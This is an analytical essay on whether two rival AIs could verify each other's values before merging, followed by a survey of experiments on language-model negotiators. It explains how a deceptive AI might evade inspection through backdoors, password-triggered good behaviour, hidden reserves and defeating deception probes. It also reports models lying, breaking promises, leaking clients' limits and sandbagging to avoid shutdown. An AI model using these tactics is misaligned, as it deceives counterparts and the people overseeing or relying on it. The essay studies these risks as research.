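Neither side wants to hand over its resources first, because the other might then keep its own. They can reduce this risk by designing the successor to pursue A's goals alone if only A hands over, B's alone if only B does, and the mix once both have. The design needs an agreed inventory, though, because otherwise B could hand over nine tenths of what it has and claim that was everything.

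### How good an inspection has to be

Max H, a participant in that discussion, compares inspection to an airport checkpoint. A checkpoint only has to make smuggling risky enough that passengers do better by leaving contraband at home, so its designers needn't be cleverer than every smuggler. Another participant answers that a smuggler's worst outcome is prison, while an AI that misjudges its rival might be eliminated, so its possible loss is unbounded.

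But refusing to merge is dangerous too. A wins the war 60 per cent of the time, so it has a 40 per cent chance of being eliminated if it fights. A expects 0.48 from war and 0.6 from an honest merger. If successful cheating by B would leave A with nothing, A should still merge as long as the chance of B succeeding is below 20 per cent.

B expects 0.4 from an honest merger and 0.32 from war. The table shows how likely A must be to catch a lie for B to do better by being honest. In the last column, B has put some of its resources at risk beforehand, as enemies do when they exchange hostages, so it gets only 0.1 if A catches it lying.

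| What B gets if A doesn't catch it | Chance of detection needed if detection leads to war | Chance needed if B has put resources at risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, by overstating its strength | 56% | 25% |
| 0.6, by overstating it more | 71% | 40% |
| Everything, by taking over the successor | 88% | 67% |

A therefore needs only a good estimate of how often its inspections would catch a rival that had prepared for them, rather than certainty. That estimate may be hard to get if A has never inspected such a rival.

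### Whether A is looking at the real B

Advanced AIs could copy themselves and let their rivals examine the copies for as long as they liked. Researchers on AI conflict offered this as a reason for optimism, but a reader asked how anyone would know that a copy was genuine. One of the researchers agreed that the optimistic case can gloss over this problem. Some papers study programs that read each other's code, but the researcher knew of none that explains how an agent would find out whether it had been given the right code. The researchers had assumed that AIs might solve such practical problems in ways humans can't foresee. But AIs might also find unforeseen ways to deceive, and the researcher wasn't sure whether the deceiver or the examiner would benefit as both became more intelligent.

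The strongest reason to expect deception is that B controls everything A sees. Even B's real source code wouldn't prove what its machines do. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for a machine, can insert a hidden function that appears nowhere in the code. A could attach instruments to B's processors, but B may run on millions of them. B could condense itself into one machine small enough to inspect, but inspecting that machine would tell A little about the rest of B.

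Some physical tests, however, are hard to fake. Suppose A writes a program that takes 10 seconds on the chip B claims to be using and at least 20 seconds on any other machine imitating that chip. If the answer arrives in about 10 seconds, it probably came from the declared chip. A has to know how far away the chip is, since a signal takes more than two seconds to reach the Moon and return. A also has to know the fastest chip B could have, and B may have a faster one that it hasn't disclosed.

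A can also use random inspection. Suppose B builds nine machines to the agreed design, A chooses eight at random to take apart, and the ninth becomes the successor. If B tampers with one machine, A finds it eight times out of nine (89 per cent), which is just enough to deter a takeover in the table. If B tampers with more than one, A always finds at least one. If B builds 100 machines and tampers with one, A has a 99 per cent chance of finding it by taking apart 99. These figures assume that A can recognise tampering when it takes a machine apart.

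### What B keeps elsewhere

A perfect inspection of one machine wouldn't show that B has no others. PaulK, another participant in the LessWrong discussion, suggests that B could keep logs detailed enough for A to confirm that a certain program is running, but notes that this doesn't rule out other programs running at the same time. To prevent that, A would have to know how much computing power B has and use up whatever the program leaves free.

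Suppose B has 100 units of computing power and the agreed program needs 30. A could require B to use the other 70 on puzzles that take a lot of computing to solve but very little to check. If B has a method twice as fast as any A knows, it solves them with 35 units and has 35 left over. B could also have understated its total. B would be vulnerable while all its computers were busy, so PaulK thinks this approach would suit only a short negotiation or a relationship in which one side is much stronger.

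B gains from hiding assets even if it never uses them to attack. If it conceals 5 per cent of the universe's resources and the successor divides the rest 60-40, B gets 0.38 + 0.05 = 0.43 instead of the 0.4 it would get by hiding nothing. The case for deception is strongest here, because A would have to search everywhere, while a stored copy of an AI may be tiny and give off no heat until something activates it.

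Large reserves are harder to hide. Computers and factories use energy and release heat, so A can compare what B declares with what its territory produces and consumes. The successor could also watch for hidden assets after the merger, when it controls nearly everything. Suppose it would seize any reserve it found and cut B's share to 0.2. B would then expect to lose by hiding 5 per cent if the chance of discovery were above 13 per cent. This penalty can deter B even though B will no longer exist when it is applied, because B cares now about what the successor will make. But the penalty also gives A a reason to plant false evidence that B hid something.

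### Reading values from code

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. It follows that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually betray A. If A had a perfect detector of betrayal, it could take any program, seal it off so that it couldn't affect anything, and add an instruction to betray A as soon as the program stopped. A could then use the detector to determine whether the original program ever stops, which Turing proved impossible. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every question about what programs compute, except trivial ones whose answer is the same for all programs.

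This helps a liar less than we might expect. The theorem means no method works for every program, but A can refuse to merge with a program it can't analyse. An honest B can write its code so that A can follow it, and attach a proof that it behaves as promised. Checking such a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

A theorem of the logician Martin Löb also seems to apply directly to equals. It implies that a consistent formal system of the usual kind can't prove that everything it proves is true, so an AI that trusts only what it can prove can't establish in its own system that another AI using the same system will reach only true conclusions. Some people infer that an agent can be sure only of agents weaker than itself, but A needs to know what B will do in the merger, not that all of B's reasoning is sound. *Proof of Collusion* discusses programs that each cooperate if they can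 prove that the other will. Löb's theorem makes this proof possible when two such programs meet. The post suggests that AIs could combine this with cryptography and formal proofs about neural networks to cooperate very widely, and warns that this might be very bad.

Marcellino, in *Joey Marcellino's Shortform*, objects that a superintelligence's "source code" will probably be a neural network, for which proofs of this kind may need far too much computing. A commenter guesses that this won't hold for AIs that have spent a long time improving themselves. Leskelä also thinks this could change, because AIs could make more deals if they redesigned themselves to be readable. But she points out that we read even simple brains poorly. Nobody can use a snapshot of a salamander's brain to predict its next move, and researchers still don't understand most of what a worm with 302 neurons does, although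 they have a map of its connections.

Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that whoever trains a model can hide behaviour in it that no feasible amount of testing will find. For example, a bank's loan model could work normally until an applicant made a tiny change to the form that only the model's trainer knew about. For certain simple kinds of model, the behaviour stays hidden even from someone who has every parameter and all the training data. The proofs assume, as most cryptography does, that certain mathematical problems are hard. They show that having all of a model's parameters isn't always enough to find hidden behaviour, but not that a superintelligence could hide its values, because they concern models that sort inputs into categories and the result about full access covers only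 a few designs.

Watching the training isn't always enough either, because in one case the planter only needs to tamper with the random numbers used in it. A and B should therefore generate those numbers together when they build their successor. A can also sometimes remove planted behaviour from a model without being able to tell whether it was there, as Goldwasser and other colleagues showed in 2024 for some simple tasks.

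A is more likely to spot deception in the successor than in B, because A and B can choose a readable design for the successor. But the successor can pass inspection even if its objective is based on a lie about what B wants.

### Whether B behaves differently under inspection

If A can't read B's values, it can run a copy of B and watch what it does. But the copy may work out that it's in a test and behave well until the test is over. In the strongest version of this deception, the copy doesn't need to recognize the test. B could arrange beforehand for the copy to cooperate until it receives a secret password of 256 random binary digits. A would have to try up to 2^256 passwords, more than any computer could get through. If A can read the code, it may notice the password check. But if the check is spread through a neural network, A might not find it, so this problem is no easier to solve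 than reading B's values.

A's best advantage is that it controls everything the copy experiences. It can run the copy thousands of times from the same starting point, changing one detail each time, and the copy won't remember the earlier runs. It can also stage a convincing version of the moment when betrayal would pay off. If the copy can't tell the staged moment from a real one, it has to behave the same way in both. DiGiovanni and Clifton's simulating programs rely on the same condition.

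A long record of honest dealing is less informative. Leskelä notes that if the stakes rise over time, most agents will prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they plan to do later. A merger is the highest-stakes deal that A and B will make, and they will have no later deals to keep them honest.

### What depends on equal ability

Simulation works best when A is stronger than B. To run a full copy of B at normal speed, A needs at least as much computing power as B uses, plus enough to simulate a convincing world around the copy. If A has the same total as B and can spare only half, the copy runs at half speed at best, and it may detect the test if it can use anything as an outside clock. This is why one participant in *How could AIs see each other's source code?* thinks an AI would need a large advantage in capability to confirm a rival's motives.

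Proofs don't have this limitation. Around 1990, computer scientists found that a checker with modest computing power can verify a much stronger prover's claims by asking it a series of random questions. A false claim passes each round only by luck, so the checker can make the risk of error as small as it likes by adding rounds. A weaker AI can therefore check a stronger one's claim, but only if the claim is mathematically precise. B could prove that a program with a particular digital fingerprint produced a particular answer, and could use the zero-knowledge proofs described earlier to keep the program secret. "B wants thumbtacks" isn't yet that precise, and nobody has shown how to make it so for a neural network.

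The same participant argues that whatever makes it hard for humans to align an AI with their goals must also make it hard for two AIs to trust each other. The problems overlap, but an honest B wants A to succeed in checking its claims, while an AI may not help the humans trying to align it. B can redesign itself, open its factories and pay for the inspection. A can treat a refusal as a bad sign, though B may also refuse because it fears for its secrets.

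Two AIs with the same overall ability would still know different things. Leskelä suggests that local blind spots from their different histories and goals might be enough for deception to work. B may also have spent centuries preparing a lie that A must detect during the negotiation. Access to information and time could therefore matter as much as intelligence.

Cryptography gives a rough idea of what happens when all of these are equal. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, so the side that hides something usually wins. But checking a digital signature is also easier than forging one, so the side that fakes something usually loses. If inspections between AIs work similarly, B could hide weapons it has more easily than fake weapons it doesn't have, so A would have more to fear from hidden reserves than from exaggerated strength.

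## What present AI negotiators do

No existing AI could merge with a rival or fight it for the universe, so nobody can test a value handshake directly. But in experiments, language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, bargain with each other over prices, contracts and shared resources. Researchers choose each side's private values, so they can compare what a model claims with the truth. These experiments are weak evidence about a merger because a prompt assigns the goals, the stakes are points or imaginary dollars, and neither side can inspect the other or start a war. In this section, a "lie" means a false or misleading statement, regardless of what is happening inside the model.

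### How often models misstate what they want

Negotiating programs began to bluff before modern chatbots existed. Lewis and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained neural networks to divide a few books, hats and balls by exchanging messages in English, with each side privately valuing the items differently. Some agents learned, without being programmed to, to show interest in an item that was worthless to them and later give it up as if this were a concession. For example, an agent that wanted only the ball could ask for the hats as well, then trade them for the ball. Ordinary haggling, unlike a fixed budget of points, doesn't limit how much a side can claim to care about.

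Current models often mislead, but how often depends heavily on the situation. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models negotiate cases adapted from business-school courses, in which each side's payoffs were private. The models bargained competently. In a property sale against trained students, GPT-5 took about 60 per cent of the available gains. Another model, judging the transcripts without knowing which models had produced them, estimated the lie rate at about 11 per cent for Grok 4, 34 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 40 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

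Models often lied more when only a price was at stake. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lying rate was 23 per cent in negotiations over several issues and 50 per cent in haggling over one price, and o4-mini's was 6 per cent and 47 per cent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a price negotiation gives models more chances to make claims nobody can check, such as having a cheaper quote from someone else. A merger between two AIs that can't read each other's code would give them at least as many chances.

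Models also mislead without permission. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a game about a shared environment in which agents announce their next move. Agents' moves didn't match their announcements in 44 per cent of cases when the rules didn't permit lying, and in 65 per cent when the rules permitted it. Some agents could have changed their minds, but this wouldn't explain why permission to lie increased the mismatches. Direct betrayal stayed rare, at 2 per cent or less of announcements.

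It is less clear whether models plan to deceive. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), three models played six standard games, and each wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. The same model broke its announcements from 0 to 98.6 per cent of the time, depending on the game. Where this happened most often, more than 90 per cent of the broken announcements were already planned in private. But *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), which examined models' written reasoning, found that most models broke promises without recognising it. Both findings can be true, because a model can plan an action that contradicts its announcement without noting the contradiction. Written reasoning may also leave out part of what drives the choice.

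*When Agents Lie* found that some models treated an announcement as binding, while others treated the same announcement as talk with no consequences. The models that treated it as talk earned more from the first round on, and the gap didn't close over ten rounds. Two AIs of different designs might likewise disagree about whether a report of one's values is a promise or an opening bid.

### Whether lying pays

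The most direct test so far found that models with an advantage misled their rivals and still did badly. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), five models haggled over ten cheap goods. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's minimum price was between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's maximum was between $2.10 and $3.00. For up to six rounds, each side sent a message and named a price. If the buyer's price was at least the seller's, they traded at the midpoint between the two prices.

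In some trials only one side knew both limits. In theory, that side should take most of the gains from trade, because it knows the worst deal the other side will accept. The table shows what it got and how a judge model rated its honesty, where 0 is an outright lie, 1 is misleading but technically true, 2 is keeping quiet and 4 is complete openness.

| Model | Informed seller's share of the gains | Informed buyer's share of the gains | Honesty as seller | Honesty as buyer |
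| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.7% | 31.8% | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.1% | 35.1% | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 36.9% | 1.20 | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.8% | 33.4% | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.7% | 34.5% | 1.25 | 1.23 |

The informed side always got less than half. A Sonnet 4.6 seller got 48 per cent when both sides knew both limits, but only 29 per cent when the buyer didn't know the seller's limit. The uninformed side tended to open with an extreme price. The informed side moved towards that price, and its misleading claims weren't convincing enough to offset this. The experiment had no group of informed models that had to be honest, so we can't tell whether the lies helped a little or not at all.

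Almost every negotiation ended in a deal, but that doesn't show lying is harmless. Both sides knew the buyer's limit was above the seller's, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem about failed trades doesn't apply.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that training a model to earn more made it less honest. They rewarded a small model, Qwen3-8B, only for its share of the gains. Training it as a buyer lowered the price by about 45 per cent of the available gains and reduced its honesty score by 0.35. Training it as a seller raised the price by 35 to 47 per cent and reduced its honesty score by up to 0.72. In one version the average price was above the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money. But the messages stayed bland, and the trained models gained mainly by naming tougher prices. When one model learned both roles by playing against itself, it closed fewer deals, and total gains fell by up to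 14 per cent of those available.

Other results are mixed. In *PieArena*, a side that lied more than its opponent got a slightly larger share, by about 1.9 percentage points for a typical difference in lying. This is only an association, since a model that lies more may also bargain harder in other ways. *Evolving Deception* (2026) found that bidding agents deceived in more than 84 per cent of cases by default, and that telling them deception was allowed made them deceive more but not win more. Parco and Murphy's human bargainers also misstated their values when it earned them nothing.

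Hiding a defect seems to earn sellers more than lying about their limit. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), the seller knew of a transmission fault that the buyer didn't. Every seller model concealed it, and a monitoring system flagged between 83 and 179 deceptions per 100 negotiations, depending on the models. Sellers got higher prices without the monitor than with it. Hiding a fault is closer to lying about strength than the lies in the rice negotiations are, because a fault changes what the goods are worth to the buyer, just as one side's strength changes what a war is worth to the other.

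### Giving both sides the truth

If models mislead each other about private values, an obvious remedy is to reveal those values. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models, in most trials pairing or grouping copies of the same model. At the lowest level of disclosure, each agent knew only its own values. At the coarse level, it also learned something general about the other side's values, such as which of two goods the other side preferred. At the full level, it learned the other side's exact values.

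In the first setting, agents exchanged two kinds of resources, and in the second they haggled over one good. In the third, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price. The table gives some of the results as a percentage of the greatest possible gains, except that in haggling an even split scores 100 and no deal scores 0.

| Setting and model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
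| Exchange, GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 | 90.8 |
| Exchange, Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 | 85.6 |
| Haggling, GPT-6 Sol | 71 | 83 |
| Haggling, Grok 4.7 | 71 | 17 |
| Auction, Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| Auction, Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |

Full disclosure often made things worse, because an agent that knows how much the other side can give up may demand more. In the auctions, sellers who knew everyone's values asked for more and most buyers offered less, so many trades fell through even though everybody could see they would help. Grok 4.7 reached more agreements in haggling, but they were very lopsided. For comparison, a 95-5 split would score 19.

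The order of moves explains part of the lopsidedness. When the rules allowed only one offer and one reply, GPT-5.1 sellers with full information took 97 per cent of the gains if they made the offer and less than 1 per cent if they replied. With coarse information, they took 69 and 27 per cent. The advantage with full information is the one A had in Fearon's model when it could make a final offer to a rival whose limit it knew.

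Disclosure helped more when the problem was harder. With ten kinds of resource instead of two, nine of the ten models gained more from full than from coarse disclosure, since there were many more possible exchanges to search through. The benefit also depended on who received the information. When a mediator that maximised total gains knew the exact values, and both sides only had to accept or reject its proposal, the outcomes were nearly the best possible. In direct negotiation over the same markets, coarse disclosure did better than full disclosure.

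This matters for a merger because a merging rule is more like the mediator than the haggling. A and B might do best if the procedure that designs the successor knows their exact values while each side learns only the result. But the experimenters gave the mediator the agents' true values, so the agents didn't have to prove them and couldn't lie to it. The study also didn't measure how often agents lied, though it gives examples. In one, GPT-5.1 called a counteroffer "more balanced" although it raised GPT-5.1's own share from 27 to 93 per cent. Its rival objected, and they settled on a fairer deal.

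Disclosure doesn't make agents keep their word either. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) tested pairs of models that shared a stock of resources, which each needed for its own projects. If they took more than existed, both got nothing. All the models could find the best plan alone with full information, but pairs often missed it. Showing one pair, Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, each other's projects raised their joint score from 79.6 to 85.3 per cent of the maximum. They didn't find the best plan more often, and a judge model found that they abandoned an agreement in 13.8 per cent of rounds, compared with 14.8 per cent without disclosure. A successor that replaced both agents would avoid the problem of abandoned agreements.

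### Delegates that tell too much

Some negotiators instead tell truths that hurt the side they represent. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) had 17 models bargain for a simulated person over things like refunds, bills and second-hand sales. The person set a limit the agent must never go beyond, a range of offers that needed approval, and some facts to keep secret. The opponent was a fixed program that responded to what the agent revealed. If the agent disclosed its limit, the program offered exactly that and refused to improve on it. One agent seeking a credit on an internet bill turned down $140 but mentioned that its client would settle for $145, and it got $145.

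The models broke at least one duty to the person they represented in 48 per cent of the 13,755 agreements they reached. They accepted terms worse than the person's limit, acted without a required approval or revealed a secret. The rate ranged from 18 per cent for the best model to 96 per cent for the worst. Models that reached more agreements generally also represented the person better, so the number of deals is a fair guide to which model to choose, but it doesn't reliably show whether a model kept its duties in a particular deal.

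In 16 of the 17 models, agents revealed the limit more often than they accepted something beyond it. A simple rule-following program that never revealed it got 70 per cent of the gains available to a faithful agent, and adding one sentence that stated the limit reduced this to zero. The loss from disclosure may be smaller in practice, since the opponent was designed to exploit any disclosure, while the models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested made poor use of what they knew. Liu didn't measure how often the agents lied to the opponent.

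Liu tested code that blocked one model from making unauthorised agreements. It stopped nearly all of them but did nothing to stop the model from revealing the worst deal it could accept. A similar rule would be only a partial safeguard if A and B sent delegates into a secure box to negotiate a merger. Even if each delegate were forbidden to accept a deal worse than war, a delegate that revealed this limit might get nothing better.

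### Doing badly on purpose

Researchers have studied hidden strength mostly by testing whether models deliberately underperform, which they call sandbagging. According to *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that leading models can sandbag when a prompt leads them to believe that a high score would have bad consequences for them, such as being shut down. The 2026 paper finds that cues in the prompt can be enough to cause sandbagging, without any training to deceive. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites 2024 work by Meinke and colleagues in which some models underperformed strategically without being told to.

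Someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test should score about as well as a guesser. A much worse score suggests that they know the right answers and are avoiding them, and psychologists have long used this to catch people who fake memory loss. *Below-Chance Blindness* tried this on small models instructed to do badly, but the models didn't systematically avoid the right answers, so the test wouldn't have caught them.

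A test can show that a model has an ability, but not that it has no others. If B solves a hard problem under fair conditions, A learns that B can solve it, but A learns much less if B fails. This fits the guess from cryptography that B could hide real weapons more easily than it could fake weapons it lacks. But the experiments concern test scores and penalties described in a prompt, and none of the models was hiding its strength from a rival it might fight.

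### Catching another model's lies

Models bargaining with each other are not very suspicious. In the haggling experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the judge rated how readily a bargainer believed claims it could not verify, on a scale where 2 means weighing them critically and 3 means tending to trust them. Scores ranged from 2.25 to 2.69 when only one side had secrets, and most fell slightly below 2 when both did. The judge could recognise lies because it knew both sides' true limits, but a bargainer would not know a rival's hidden limits.

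A more ambitious method examines a model's activations, the numbers that its network computes as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to distinguish honest from deceptive statements using these activations. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. The probes were nearly perfect on clean data at every model size, but changes in writing style made them less reliable, especially for larger models. For the largest model, some changes reduced the probe's accuracy to chance.

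The paper attributes most of the weakness to how researchers usually train probes, rather than to model size. Adding training examples in varied styles largely fixed it, which is encouraging if A can anticipate how B might express itself. But 27 billion parameters is small by current standards, so these results don't show whether probes would work on the most capable models.

New kinds of lies are harder to detect. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) notes that detectors trained on one type of lie often fail on another, particularly when nothing in the conversation reveals the lie. A false claim to want thumbtacks is such a lie. A would also need examples of B lying to train a probe. The researchers could instruct models to deceive, but A would have to catch B in known lies or stage situations in which a copy of B might lie.

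B could also prepare for the inspection. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* cites work in which further training reduced probes to chance accuracy while the model kept deceiving. In all the other tests, the model did not resist, and the researchers had complete access to it and could try as many probes as they liked. A good detection rate under those conditions is weak evidence that A could catch deception by an equally capable rival that expected to be inspected.

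### Recovering a utility function

The bargaining experiments supplied each side's goals in the prompt, so they couldn't show whether a model has goals of its own. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tried to find out by repeatedly asking models to choose between two outcomes. They then fitted a utility function to the answers. It gave each outcome an average value and some random variation, to allow for a model choosing inconsistently between outcomes it valued almost equally.

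Larger models gave more consistent answers. They were less likely to prefer one outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Their valuations of gambles also came closer to the average value of the prizes, weighted by probability, as expected utility theory requires. Some of the recovered preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o appeared to value lives in some countries more than lives in others. Probes of the models' activations could predict the fitted values, which suggests that something inside the network corresponds to them.

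Critics doubt that such answers reveal stable preferences. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the cultural values models express in surveys shift with details that shouldn't matter, such as how the questions present the options. Forced choices can also mislead, because a model that is indifferent between two outcomes still has to pick one. If an irrelevant detail of the wording tips it the same way each time, its consistent answers will look like a preference.

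Even if the preferences were stable, a merger would need more than this method can provide. The fitted utility function, like any other, can't show how much B cares compared with A. If B were a capable liar, it could also choose a false utility function and answer every question in line with it, so A couldn't use consistency to tell it from an honest B. The probes don't remove this problem, because Mazeika and colleagues trained them to predict the values fitted to a model's own choices. If B's choices were false, A's probe would learn to predict the false values.
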